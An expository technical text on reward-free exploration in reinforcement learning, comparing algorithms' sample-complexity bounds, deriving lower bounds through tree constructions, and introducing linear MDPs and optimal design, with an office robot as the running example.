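Kaufmann and colleagues tested RF-UCRL on a chain of 31 states. The agent starts in the middle and has 20 steps to move left or right, but each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. The only reward is at the right end. In 48 runs, a random policy failed to reach the ends of the chain, while RF-UCRL explored all of it. RF-UCRL's value estimates were nearly as accurate as those of an idealised learner that can sample any state directly. An algorithm given the reward during exploration learned faster and concentrated on the part of the chain near the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues left the algorithm of Jin and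 colleagues out of the comparison because its guarantee specifies N₀ and N only up to unknown constants. RF-UCRL avoids this problem because its stopping rule is based on the data it collects.

RF-Express, by Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, keeps this loop but changes the bonus:

Wₕ(s, a) = min { H, 15H² · β/n + (1 + 1/H) · Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · max Wₕ₊₁(s′, b) }.

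The bonus now shrinks with 1/n instead of 1/√n, because W tracks the squared error and the error of an average shrinks with 1/√n. Ménard and colleagues prove that the error at the starting state is at most 3e√W + W for every policy and every reward, where e ≈ 2.718. RF-Express stops when this bound is at most ε/2.

Working with squared errors saves a factor of H, because the analysis can then use the H² bound on the sum of the next-state values' variances. Reward-aware algorithms use this bound by including a variance estimate in the bonus, but without a reward there is no value function whose variance they could estimate. Ménard and colleagues instead rely on the bound holding for every reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the reward-dependent variances from the counts, so W can be computed from the counts alone, without a reward.

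The rest of the calculation resembles the one for RF-UCRL. Bonuses of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n add up to about log n, so over T episodes the values of W at the starting state sum to about H³SAβ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, their square roots sum to at most √(T · H³SAβ). Setting this equal to Tε gives

Õ(H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε²),

or H³S²A/ε² when S is the larger part. This bound also has no separate lower-order term, but its constant is 5587e⁶, about 2.3 million, times the square of a logarithm. For the office robot at ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the formula without constants gives 115 million episodes, while the theorem with its constants guarantees only that RF-Express stops within about 5 × 10¹⁷. It may stop earlier, because the stopping rule depends on the data.

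The new bonus also changes where the robot goes. Suppose the robot in the three-room building receives a bonus for the room in which it ends up and always tries the door with the higher expected bonus. It settles into trying the archive door in about 25% of episodes if the bonus is 1/√n, and in 58% if the bonus is 1/n. The 58% exactly matches the result for the log-occupancy target, because rewards proportional to 1/n always point in the direction in which the sum of log occupancies rises fastest.

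### Optimising the mix of policies

Li and colleagues maximise the sum of log occupancies explicitly. To do so they need the occupancies of all policies, which depend on the unknown transitions, so they build up this knowledge one step at a time. The distribution of the starting state is the same for every policy, and N episodes are enough to estimate it. Once the algorithm can predict where any policy will be at step h, it proceeds as follows:

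1. Compute a mix of policies that covers step h well according to the current estimates.
2. Run N episodes with this mix and estimate the transitions at step h. If a state and action have too few records (the cutoff is of order H³S³A³), set their estimated transition probabilities to zero.
3. Combine these transitions with the occupancies at step h to predict the occupancies at step h + 1.

After the last step, the algorithm computes one mix that covers all steps together and runs K episodes with it. The planner uses only these K episodes, but the algorithm runs K + NH episodes in total.

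Even finding a good mix on paper is hard, because a policy for the office robot consists of 600 decisions with four options each, so there are 4⁶⁰⁰ deterministic policies. The Frank–Wolfe method, a standard technique from convex optimisation, builds the mix one policy at a time. In each round it assigns every state, action and step the reward

1 / (1/(KH) + dₕ(s, a)),

where d is the occupancy of the current mix and 1/(KH) prevents division by zero. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for this reward, and the method adds it to the mix with a suitable weight. The value of a policy under this reward is almost exactly its sum of coverage ratios. When even the best policy scores no more than 2SAH, the method can stop, because the mix then covers every policy to within a factor of two of the theoretical optimum. This happens after O(SAH log(KH)) rounds. The robot does not move during any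 of them, since all the calculations use the estimated model.

With this coverage, K = Õ(H³SA/ε²) episodes are enough for a finite list of reward functions whose length is polynomial in S, A and H. For the guarantee that covers every reward function, K is S times as large. Li and colleagues assume in both results that ε is sufficiently small.

How small ε has to be depends on how many episodes the algorithm uses to predict the occupancies. The theorem requires N to be at least of order √(H⁹S⁷A⁷K). Inserting K = H³SA/ε² gives N = H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, and since the algorithm uses N episodes for each of H steps, the lower-order term is H⁷S⁴A⁴/ε. The theorem also requires N to be at most KH. Together, the two conditions require K to be at least of order (HSA)⁷, however large ε is.

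Ridel and Cohen explain this term differently. They write that each Frank–Wolfe iteration runs a low-regret algorithm, and that the large number of iterations produces the high powers of S, A and H. But the iterations in the published algorithm consist of dynamic programming on the estimated model and use no episodes. The algorithm uses episodes to estimate the occupancies accurately enough for the optimisation to be meaningful. Their comparison table also lists the term as H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, which leaves out the repetition over H steps.

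### A single run with falling rewards

Ridel and Cohen combine the two stages of learning the transitions and optimising the coverage. Their algorithm begins with no records and repeats one loop for T episodes:

1. Run an episode with the current policy.
2. Give every state, action and step the reward 1/(c + n), where n is the number of visits before this episode and c is a constant.
3. Pass these rewards to an online learning algorithm, which returns the policy for the next episode, and update the counts.

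The algorithm then uses the average of the T policies as its exploration policy and runs it for a second batch of episodes to collect data for the planner.

The rewards here change after every episode, so EULER, which requires a fixed reward, would not work. Ridel and Cohen adapt an algorithm by Rosenberg and Mansour for rewards that change arbitrarily. The algorithm keeps a set of transition models consistent with the data. After each episode, it moves the planned occupancy measure slightly towards the current rewards while keeping it consistent with one of these models. Its regret is the gap between the total reward it collects and what the best single policy would have collected over the same episodes.

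Low regret on these rewards implies good coverage, by an argument in three steps. The first is to bound the total reward the learner collects. Successive visits to the same state, action and step earn about 1/c, 1/(c + 1), 1/(c + 2) and so on, which adds up to at most about log T. The total over all states, actions and steps is therefore at most of order SAH log T.

We next compare this with any fixed policy whose occupancy is d. Rewards only fall over time, so in each of the T episodes the policy would have collected at least what it would collect under the final rewards. Its total is therefore at least T · Σ d/(c + n), where n is now the final count. Where n is well above c, we can ignore c, and T/n is about 1/d̄, where d̄ is the occupancy of the exploration policy. This lower bound is then approximately Σ d/d̄, the sum of coverage ratios.

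Finally, the fixed policy can beat the learner by at most the regret, so for every policy

Σ d/d̄ ≲ SAH log T + regret.

When c is of order SH², the regret is also of order SAH, up to logarithmic factors. The exploration policy is therefore within logarithmic factors of the ideal bound SAH, even though the algorithm never solves the log-occupancy problem directly.

The choice of c also determines the lower-order term. A large c keeps the rewards small, and with them the regret that comes from not knowing the transitions. But the second step of the argument works only where the robot has made at least about c visits. Ridel and Cohen can ignore a state, action and step if the exploration policy is there with probability below about ε/(SAH²). To make c visits at this rate, the robot needs

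T ≈ SH² · SAH²/ε = S²AH⁴/ε

episodes. This is smaller than the corresponding term of Jin and colleagues by a factor of S²H³, because every episode of the single run improves the same estimates. The full bound for a finite list is Õ(H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε).

The online algorithm saves episodes but requires more computation. After each episode, it solves a convex optimisation problem with about S²AH variables. Ridel and Cohen estimate that a general-purpose solver needs on the order of (S²AH)³ operations, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ per episode for the office robot, although they point to an equivalent form of the problem that is easier to solve. The computing time of Li and colleagues' algorithm is nearly proportional to the amount of data once K is large.

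### When lower-order terms dominate

The table lists the bounds without constants and logarithms. The last two columns apply them to a small environment with S = 10, A = 2 and H = 5. "Crossover" is the value of ε below which the leading term is larger than the lower-order term.

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Leading term | Lower-order term | Crossover | Episodes at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
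| Zero-reward R-max (Jin and colleagues) | Every-reward | H¹¹S²A/ε³ | None listed | – | 9.8 trillion |
| One reward per state (Jin and colleagues) | Every-reward | H⁵S²A/ε² | H⁷S⁴A/ε | 0.0004 | 16 billion |
| RF-UCRL (Kaufmann and colleagues) | Every-reward | H⁴S²A/ε² | None | – | 12.5 million |
| RF-Express (Ménard and colleagues) | Every-reward | H³S²A/ε² | None | – | 2.5 million |
| Frank–Wolfe mix (Li and colleagues) | Every-reward | H³S²A/ε² | H⁷S^(9/2)A⁴/ε | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | Over 10¹⁴ |
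| Single online run (Ridel and Cohen) | Every-reward | H³S²A/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε | 0.2 | 3.8 million |
| UCBZero (Zhang and colleagues) | Finite-list | H⁵SA/ε² | None listed | – | 6.3 million |
| Frank–Wolfe mix (Li and colleagues) | Finite-list | H³SA/ε² | H⁷S⁴A⁴/ε | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Over 10¹⁴ |
| Single online run (Ridel and Cohen) | Finite-list | H³SA/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε | 0.02 | 1.5 million |

UCBZero, the earliest algorithm for the finite-list guarantee, is model-free, which means that it learns action values directly without estimating the transitions.

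The two algorithms with the best leading term for a finite list differ greatly in how small ε must be before that term exceeds the lower-order term. For Li and colleagues, this happens when ε < 1/(H⁴S³A³), which is 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the small environment, or 10⁻⁶ if we use their lower-order term as Ridel and Cohen print it. Rewards in this environment add up to at most 5 per episode, so hardly anyone would ask for such accuracy, and at ε = 10⁻⁶ the leading term alone is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ episodes. For Ridel and Cohen's algorithm, the two terms are equal at ε = 1/(HS) = 0.02, where the leading term is about 6 million episodes. At ε = 0.1, the lower-order term accounts for 1.25 million of the 1.5 million episodes.

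Because of lower-order terms, the guarantee for every reward can have a smaller bound than the weaker guarantee for a finite list. A dataset that serves every reward also serves any finite list, so RF-Express also works for a short list of errands. Its bound is lower than Ridel and Cohen's finite-list bound whenever ε is above (S − 1)/(SH), which is 0.18 in the small environment and 0.05 in the office building. Ignoring constants, the office robot at ε = 1/2 would need 115 million episodes with RF-Express and 1.16 billion with the single online run. The constant of RF-Express is in the millions, so this comparison does not settle which algorithm would finish first.

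The same terms determine when a shared dataset is worth collecting. Steier compares the every-reward guarantee with learning each task separately, which takes H³SA/ε² samples per task, and finds that the shared dataset needs fewer samples in total from roughly S tasks. If only the leading terms counted, a finite-list dataset would need fewer samples from the second task onwards. With Ridel and Cohen's lower-order term included, the number of tasks has to exceed 1 + SHε. This threshold is 2 at ε = 0.02 in the small environment and 6 at ε = 0.1, but 301 for the office robot at ε = 1/2, where RF-Express would already need fewer samples than separate learning at about 30 tasks.

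Comparing bounds across papers requires care because they scale the reward differently. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists RF-UCRL with H² and RF-Express with H, two powers fewer than in the table. It limits the total reward of an episode to 1 instead of H, so the same relative accuracy corresponds to an ε that is H times smaller, and the missing factor of H² is contained in 1/ε². Its own algorithm needs Õ(H²S²A/ε²) episodes after conversion to the usual scale, but this bound applies only to time-homogeneous environments, where data from all steps describe the same transitions. Some discrepancies are not due to scaling. For example, the table of Ménard and colleagues gives the lower-order term of Jin and colleagues with S² instead of S⁴.

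Reward-aware learning no longer has this problem. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an existing regret bound of Õ(min{√(SAH³K), HK}) holds for every number of episodes K and implies a sample complexity of Õ(SAH³/ε²) with no lower-order term. For a finite list of hidden rewards, Ridel and Cohen acknowledge a gap between their bound and the best known lower bound when ε is large.

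## What it costs to be ready for every reward

The best leading term for every reward is S times as large as the best one for a finite list of rewards. No algorithm can remove this factor, because in some environments every learner needs the extra samples.

### Errands written before and after the data

Suppose the building has a faulty lift with four buttons. Whichever button the robot presses, the lift takes it to one of 20 floors, each with probability 5%, and the robot stays there until the episode ends. The robot does not know these probabilities, so it presses the first button 1,000 times and counts how often it reaches each floor.

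If an errand chosen in advance rewards ten particular floors, the robot's estimate of its chance of reaching one of them is off by 1.3 percentage points on average, because the errors for the individual floors largely cancel out. An adversary who has seen the counts can instead reward exactly the floors that came up too often, so the errors add up and the estimate is too high by 5.5 points on average. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of presses, the robot needs about 19,000 presses to bring the adversary's 5.5 points down to 1.3. With F floors, it needs F − 1 times as many presses for the adversary's errand as for the one chosen in advance, for the same accuracy.

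### A logarithm for a list, a factor of S for everything

The general argument starts with one fixed function V that gives each next state a value between 0 and H. After N records of a state and action, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the estimated average of V is off by more than t. The bound is 2·exp(−2Nt²/H²). For m fixed functions, the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than t is at most m times as large. This step is called the union bound. To keep the result below δ, it is enough to have

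N ≥ H² · log(2m/δ) / (2t²).

At δ = 0.1, going from one reward function to 1,000 raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 9.9, so the robot needs only 3.3 times as many records.

In planning, however, V is the estimated value from the next step onwards, which depends on the data. Li and colleagues deal with this by planning backwards, so that the estimate V̂ₕ₊₁ uses only records from later steps. They also subsample the dataset to make these records independent of those at step h. Each reward function then contributes only one value function per step, and the union bound applies.

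The every-reward guarantee involves infinitely many possible functions, which Li and colleagues cover with a finite grid. Rounding each of a function's S values to a multiple of a small number η gives about (H/η)^S possible results, and every function is within η of one of them. With η = 1/K, where K is the number of episodes, the rounding hardly matters. Replacing m with the size of the grid turns log m into S · log(HK), which introduces the factor S. Jin and colleagues use a similar cover that also includes the A^S ways of choosing one action in each state, but this adds only S · log A to the logarithm.

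A grid over the errands themselves would give a worse result, with a factor of SAH instead of S, because an errand for the office robot consists of SAH = 2,400 numbers. The grid over value functions is much smaller because, at each step, the errand affects the transition error only through the 30 numbers in V̂ₕ₊₁.

The logarithm of a list's length reaches S only when the list is very long, about 10 trillion errands for S = 30. The finite-list guarantee can therefore cover some cases in which the reward depends on the data. Suppose an engineer watches the robot and revises the reward five times, each time choosing one of 100 variants under a scheme fixed before exploration. This allows about 10¹⁰ possible errands, and the logarithm of 10¹⁰ is about 23. A guarantee that holds for all of them at once also holds for the one the engineer ends up with. The engineer needs the every-reward guarantee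 only if the revisions are open-ended.

### One room with many destinations

Jin and colleagues construct environments in which the factor S is unavoidable, so even a proof that avoids the grid could not remove this factor. Their construction begins with a single room like the lift. It has A actions and leads to 2n final states, which the robot cannot leave.

Each action makes half of the 2n final states slightly more likely than the other half. The more likely states each have probability (1 + θ)/(2n) and the others (1 − θ)/(2n), where θ is a small tilt. With 20 final states and θ = 0.1, ten have a probability of 5.5% each and ten have 4.5%. The learner knows everything about the environment except which final states each action makes more likely.

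A pattern v marks each state s as favoured, with v(s) = +1, or unfavoured, with v(s) = −1. For each action, Jin and colleagues fix M candidate patterns, where M grows exponentially with n. Any two patterns, whether for the same action or different ones, agree on between 45% and 55% of the states. Such a well-separated collection is called a packing. It exists for large n because randomly drawn patterns have this property with positive probability.

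The next step is to choose rewards that reveal the patterns. To test whether action a follows pattern v, we pick another action b and one of its candidate patterns w, and ask the learner for a good policy for the reward

ν(s) = 1/2 + v(s)/3 + w(s)/6

in each final state s. An action that follows v has an expected reward of about 1/2 + θ/3. An action that follows w gets about 1/2 + θ/6, and any other action about 1/2. There are two cases:

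- If a follows v, then a is the best action for every choice of b and w.
- If a does not follow v, then b is better than a when w is b's true pattern.

In both cases the margin is at least θ/12, even after allowing for the overlap between patterns. A policy within θ/24 of the best must therefore choose action a more than half the time in the first case and less than half the time in the second. We can then determine every action's pattern from the learner's policies for all combinations, so a learner that can serve all these rewards must have identified the patterns.

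Identifying the tilted distributions takes many samples because each sample contains little information. Jin and colleagues quantify this information with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. The divergence between a tilted distribution and the uniform one is at most θ² per sample. Fano's inequality implies that reliably picking the right one of M patterns takes total information of order log M, so each action needs about (log M)/θ² samples. Since log M is proportional to n, and the required accuracy ε is proportional to θ, the A actions together need Ω(SA/ε²) episodes.

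If the learner knew the reward from the start, it would only have to estimate one number per action, which takes A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor S therefore appears even though only one room has unknown transitions.

The same argument shows that the logarithm in the union bound is necessary. Using M patterns per action requires about m = A²M² rewards, which we can list before exploration. For a smaller M, the lower bound is still A · log M/ε², which is of order A · log m/ε² when the list of rewards is long.

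### From one room to a building

Jin and colleagues then place n such rooms at the ends of a binary tree. The robot can reach any room by a known sequence of left and right turns, and from there it moves to one of 2n final states that all the rooms share. There are fewer than 4n states in total, so n is proportional to S. Each room has its own unknown patterns.

The robot now receives a reward of 1 for reaching a designated room x, and then the reward ν(s) in the final state. The tilt is so small that the choice of room and action changes the expected total from the final states by at most 1/4. Skipping x therefore loses more reward than a policy can make up elsewhere. A 1/4-optimal policy has to visit x in at least half of its episodes, and an ε-optimal policy for small ε must also choose a good action there. Since x can be any of the n rooms, the learner has to identify the patterns in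 all of them.

Each episode passes through only one of these rooms and provides no information about the others. If learning one room takes on the order of nA/θ² visits, learning all of them takes on the order of n²A/θ² episodes. The bound contains S² because the number of rooms and the number of states each room leads to are both of order S. Jin and colleagues note that most earlier lower bounds contain only the factor from the number of rooms.

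The dependence on H comes from letting the robot collect ν(s) at every remaining step. A small error in choosing the action then costs something at each of these steps. A good policy visits x with probability at least 1/2, and at least H/2 steps remain afterwards, so an ε-optimal policy can lose at most 4ε/H per step through its choice in x. The learner therefore has to detect tilts of order ε/H instead of ε, which takes H² times as many samples. The result is

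Ω(S²AH²/ε²).

This bound applies to the expected number of episodes used by any learner that achieves the every-reward guarantee with probability 1/2. It holds even if the learner's policies are random or depend on the whole history of the episode, and even if the transitions are the same at every step. An algorithm with a matching leading term exists for these time-homogeneous environments.

The constants in the construction are too small to give a useful minimum for a particular building. With 30 rooms, n can be at most 4, because n = 8 would need 31 states, so the factor n² is 16 rather than 900. The theorem allows ε up to 1/4, but the proof uses a tilt of 48ε/H and requires it to be at most 1/(8H), which holds only for ε up to 1/384. The proof therefore does not cover the office robot at ε = 1/2, although this does not change how the bound grows as ε shrinks.

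### Waiting adds another factor of H

When transitions may differ from step to step, the best algorithms need Õ(S²AH³/ε²) episodes, which is H times the lower bound of Jin and colleagues. Li and colleagues reported a widely held conjecture that the lower bound should also include this factor of H. Ridel and Cohen have now proved the conjecture by changing the tree in two ways.

They let the robot wait at the entrance for as long as it likes, and they give every room new, independent patterns at every step. The lift in the office would then have different faults at different times of day. A robot that leaves the entrance at step h′ reaches one of the rooms log₂ n steps later. It observes only how that room behaves at that moment, then stays in the final state until the episode ends.

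For each departure time h′ and room x, there are rewards for which the robot's best plan is to wait until step h′ and then leave towards x. The robot receives 1 for each step it waits before h′, 1 for leaving towards x at step h′, and 1 for being in x on arrival. Leaving at any other time reduces its total reward by at least 1. Ridel and Cohen show that an ε-optimal policy with ε ≤ 1/5 must leave towards x at step h′ with probability at least 1 − ε.

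The departure time h′ can be any step in the first quarter of the episode, so the learner faces H/4 separate copies of the earlier problem. Because most of the episode still lies ahead when the robot leaves, each copy needs of order S²AH²/ε² episodes. An episode contributes data to only one copy, so the total is

Ω(S²AH³/ε²).

This matches the leading terms of the best algorithms up to logarithms. (The proposition lists A ≥ C · log₂ S among its conditions. This is probably a slip for H ≥ C · log₂ S, the condition in the theorem of Jin and colleagues, which ensures that the tree fits into an episode.)

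### What hiding the reward costs

For a single reward that the learner knows from the start, the corresponding lower bound is Ω(SAH³/ε²), which Ridel and Cohen credit to *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2021). The bound also applies when the reward is hidden during exploration, because a learner that knows the reward can ignore it until planning.

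The upper bound of Li and colleagues for a finite list has the same order. Hiding the reward therefore does not increase the leading term of the number of episodes, apart from logarithms, as long as the list's length is at most polynomial in S, A and H. This settles Jin and colleagues' open question of whether a number of episodes proportional to S rather than S² could be enough for one fixed reward that the learner does not observe while exploring.

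| Rewards the dataset must serve | Minimum number of episodes | Office robot at ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One, known during exploration | SAH³/ε² | 3.8 million |
| A finite list, hidden during exploration | SAH³/ε² | 3.8 million |
| Every reward | S²AH³/ε² | 115 million |

The table gives leading terms for time-inhomogeneous environments, without constants and logarithms. At moderate ε, existing algorithms can still need more data for hidden rewards than for a known one because of their lower-order terms. The factor S between the last two rows is specific to tabular environments, and the corresponding gap disappears with linear features.

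### Buildings that are easier than the worst case

A lower bound of this kind shows only that at least one environment of a given size is hard, so a typical one may be easier. Li and colleagues suggest that worst-case optimality may be too conservative for some applications, and propose looking for exploration methods that adapt to the environment.

The hard building is unusual because every action in the important rooms has on the order of S possible destinations. In the office, by contrast, going north from the lobby leads either to the corridor or back to the lobby. If each action has at most B possible destinations, the error in an estimated transition depends only on the value function at those B states. The grid argument then needs (H/η)^B functions instead of (H/η)^S, so the factor S becomes B. With B = 2, the leading term for the office robot falls from 115 million to 7.7 million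 episodes, twice the number for a finite list. But an algorithm benefits only if it can recognise that each action has few possible destinations. The stopping rules of RF-UCRL and RF-Express contain S, so they would keep the robot exploring longer than necessary.

The hard building also relies on actions that are almost equally good. An action's suboptimality gap is the expected reward the agent loses by taking it once and then acting optimally. Researchers have long used these gaps to prove better guarantees for reward-aware learning. *Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises earlier work on hidden rewards for ignoring these gaps, and calls the resulting bounds "pessimistic and restricted by the worst cases".

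In the lift example, a gap between the best button and the others can reduce the number of presses needed. Suppose the best button is better than all others by ρ = 0.1, and the robot needs a policy with loss at most ε = 0.001. Estimating each button's value with an error below 0.05 is enough to identify the best button, and choosing that button gives zero loss. The number of presses then depends on 1/ρ² = 100 instead of 1/ε² = 1,000,000.

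In a larger building, ε still matters because the robot has to visit every significant room a fixed number of times, which takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε. So for a fixed gap, we expect the total number of episodes to grow like 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

Hidden rewards limit this advantage in two ways. First, a learner that sees the reward can stop trying a button once it is clearly worse than another, but a learner without a reward doesn't know which buttons it can ignore. Second, no single gap can hold for every reward. If the first button is better for one errand and the second is better for another, some weighted average of the two errands makes the buttons equally good, and nearby averages make the gap as small as we like. A gap-dependent guarantee can therefore cover only errands with a clear best action.

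Even this restriction does not remove the factor S. In the single-room construction, every reward needed to identify the patterns has a gap of at least θ/12. If θ = 12ρ and ε is below ρ/2, a learner that only serves rewards with gaps of at least ρ still has to identify all the patterns. This takes on the order of SA/ρ² episodes, with the gap ρ replacing ε in the bound.

*Multi-Reward Best Policy Identification* (Russo and Vannella, 2024) and *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (Russo and Pacchiano, 2025) consider several rewards at once. Ridel and Cohen describe both as pure exploration for identifying the best policy, and distinguish them from work that aims for coverage. Adapting to the rewards can reduce the number of episodes when the learner knows the list of rewards and finds that large parts of the building are irrelevant to it. Adapting to the transitions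 can help even without a list, for example by stopping early in a building where each action has few destinations. But the lower bounds for the every-reward guarantee already apply to learners that choose their policies and stopping time based on what they have seen, so an adaptive method can be much faster in an easy building but still needs of order S²AH³/ε² episodes in the hardest ones.

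## Linear MDPs: covering directions instead of states

The lower bound S²AH³/ε² grows with the square of the number of states, so tabular exploration is impractical when there are too many of them. If the robot's state is a camera image or an exact position, S is very large or infinite, and the robot never sees most states. It can still learn if states resemble one another in a known way. A linear MDP describes each state-action pair with a vector of d numbers, called features, and the sample bounds then depend on d instead of S and A.

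### Known features, unknown destinations

Suppose a building has a freight lift and a passenger lift, both faulty. Each takes the robot to a random destination, drawn from that lift's own unknown distribution. There are thousands of call buttons, each labelled with its probabilities of calling the freight lift and the passenger lift, such as 0.7 and 0.3. The robot cannot see which lift has come. If it knew both lifts' distributions, it could predict the probability of each destination for every button, including those it has never pressed.

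Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define a linear MDP by a known feature map φ, which assigns a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers to each state and action. For each step h there are d unknown signed measures, collected in a vector μₕ, and an unknown reward vector θₕ, such that

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(s′)⟩ and rₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩.

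Here ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d, and μ no longer stands for exploration frequencies. A signed measure is like a probability distribution, except that it may take negative values and need not sum to 1. To fix the scale, the definition requires φ(s, a) to have length at most 1, and θₕ and the vector of the d measures' totals to each have length at most √d.

In the lift example, d = 2, the button above has features (0.7, 0.3), and the two measures are the lifts' destination distributions. Each distribution sums to 1, so the vector of totals is (1, 1), which has length √2 = √d.

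A tabular MDP is the special case d = SA. Each state–action pair gets its own coordinate, and φ(s, a) is 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The corresponding entry of μₕ(s′) is Pₕ(s′ | s, a). The office robot with 30 rooms and four actions has d = 120. If the lifts can stop at any point in a continuous space, there are infinitely many states, but d is still 2. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, stress that states with similar features behave similarly, so a learner can generalise without visiting every state.

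With infinitely many destinations, no finite dataset determines μₕ completely. But planning only needs the average value of the next state. For any function V of the next state,

Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) = ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, where w = Σ μₕ(s′) · V(s′),

so the learner has to estimate only the d numbers in w. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) gives this as the reason why algorithms for linear MDPs estimate values instead of the transition model. They use least-squares value iteration (LSVI), which works backwards from the last step like dynamic programming. At each step it fits w by linear regression, with the features of the recorded state–action pairs as inputs and the estimated values of the states that followed as outputs.

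The definition also restricts the rewards, so the every-reward guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in the features. In a tabular MDP this includes all rewards, but in general it does not. With only the two lift features, an errand's reward function cannot single out one particular room unless another feature is added to mark it. The learner must also have the features from the start, and finding good ones is a separate problem.

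### Linear mixture MDPs

The linear mixture MDP has a similar name but exchanges what is known and what is unknown. Its features φ(s, a, s′) also depend on the next state, and its transitions are

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a, s′), θₕ⟩,

where θₕ now describes the transitions instead of the reward. For example, an engineer may have d simulators of the building and know that the truth is a weighted average of them, without knowing the weights. In the lift building, the robot knows the weights and has to learn the distributions. Here it knows the distributions and has to learn the weights. There are only d unknown numbers per step, so the learner can estimate the whole transition model, and the reward need not be linear. The definition limits the length of θₕ to a constant B and that of Σ φ(s, a, s′) · V(s′) to 1 for every function V with values between 0 and 1.

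*Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives two methods that return such a model after exploration, which any planning algorithm can then use. The simpler method needs Õ(d²H⁴/ε²) episodes. The refined version needs Õ((d²H³ + dH⁴)/ε²) plus a lower-order term, which matches the paper's lower bound of Ω(d²H³/ε²), up to logarithms, when d ≥ H and ε ≤ H/√d. The computation is harder than in a linear MDP because the regression features depend on V. Without a reward, the simpler method must search all possible functions V for the one with the greatest uncertainty, which is difficult in general.

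*Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang, Zhang and Gu, 2023) proves an upper bound of Õ(d²/ε²) and a matching lower bound when transitions are time-homogeneous and the total reward per episode is at most 1. The horizon appears only in logarithms. If the total reward can be as high as H, the upper bound becomes Õ(d²H²/ε²) and does not require d ≥ H.

### From visit counts to directions

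In a linear MDP, the number of visits to a state no longer measures how much the learner knows about it, since records from other states may be just as informative. The covariance matrix

Λₕ = I + Σ φ(sₕ, aₕ) φ(sₕ, aₕ)ᵀ

takes the place of the counts. The sum runs over all recorded episodes, and I is the identity matrix, which makes Λₕ invertible even before there are any data. The uncertainty about a feature vector φ is

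‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} = √(φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ).

The uncertainty √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ), multiplied by a suitable factor β, bounds the error of the regression's prediction at φ. In the tabular case Λₕ is diagonal with entries 1 + n(s, a), so the uncertainty is 1/√(1 + n), much like count-based bonuses. Jin, Wang and colleagues therefore interpret 1/(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ.

The lifts show why the direction matters. Suppose the robot presses a balanced button, with features (0.5, 0.5), 1,000 times. The covariance matrix is then

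Λ = [[251, 250], [250, 251]].

Λ multiplies vectors in the direction (1, 1), which represents the sum of the two lifts' values, by 501. It multiplies vectors in the direction (1, −1), which represents the difference between those values, by 1, as it would with no data.

If the freight lift's destinations are worth 8 on average and the passenger lift's are worth 2, every press of the balanced button has an expected value of 5. Even without noise, the regression estimates both lifts at 4.99. This is almost right for the balanced button but about 3 too low for a button that always calls the freight lift. The robot has probably taken the freight lift about 500 times, but its data do not record which trips those were.

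The table compares this dataset with two others of the same size.

| What the robot pressed 1,000 times | Effective samples, balanced button | Effective samples, freight-only button |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced button only | 1,002 | 2 |
| 60/40 and 40/60 buttons, 500 times each | 1,002 | 40 |
| Freight-only and passenger-only buttons, 500 times each | 1,002 | 501 |

All three datasets are equally informative about the balanced button, even though the third contains no record of it. Even a small variation between 60/40 and 40/60 raises the effective number of samples for the freight-only button from 2 to 40.

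### Optimal design over policies

Optimal experimental design means choosing the measurements that leave the least uncertainty. In the classical version, known as G-optimal design, the experimenter picks feature vectors directly and tries to minimize the largest value of φᵀV⁻¹φ, where V is the average of φφᵀ over the chosen measurements. Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1960 that the best achievable value is d.

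A robot can choose only a policy, and the policy leads to a whole distribution of feature vectors. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the result to this situation. Take any finite set of policies whose features at step h together span all d dimensions. Then some mixture of these policies satisfies

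E_π[φᵀ V⁻¹ φ] ≤ d for every policy π in the set,

where E_π is the average over the features that π encounters at step h, and V is the average of φφᵀ under the mixture.

The proof uses the mixture that maximises log det V. Moving a little weight towards a policy π changes this objective at the rate E_π[φᵀV⁻¹φ] − d. The first term is the derivative with respect to the weight of π. We subtract d because the other weights shrink to compensate, and the average of φᵀV⁻¹φ under the mixture is tr(V⁻¹V) = tr(I) = d. At the maximum, this rate is at most zero for every policy, as in the argument for log occupancies.

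At a single step of a tabular MDP, the two objectives are the same because V is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the mixture's occupancies dₕ(s, a).

In the lift example, splitting the presses between the freight-only and passenger-only buttons gives a worst-case value of 2, which equals d. Splitting them between the 60/40 and 40/60 buttons gives 26. With the balanced button alone, V has no inverse and the value is infinite.

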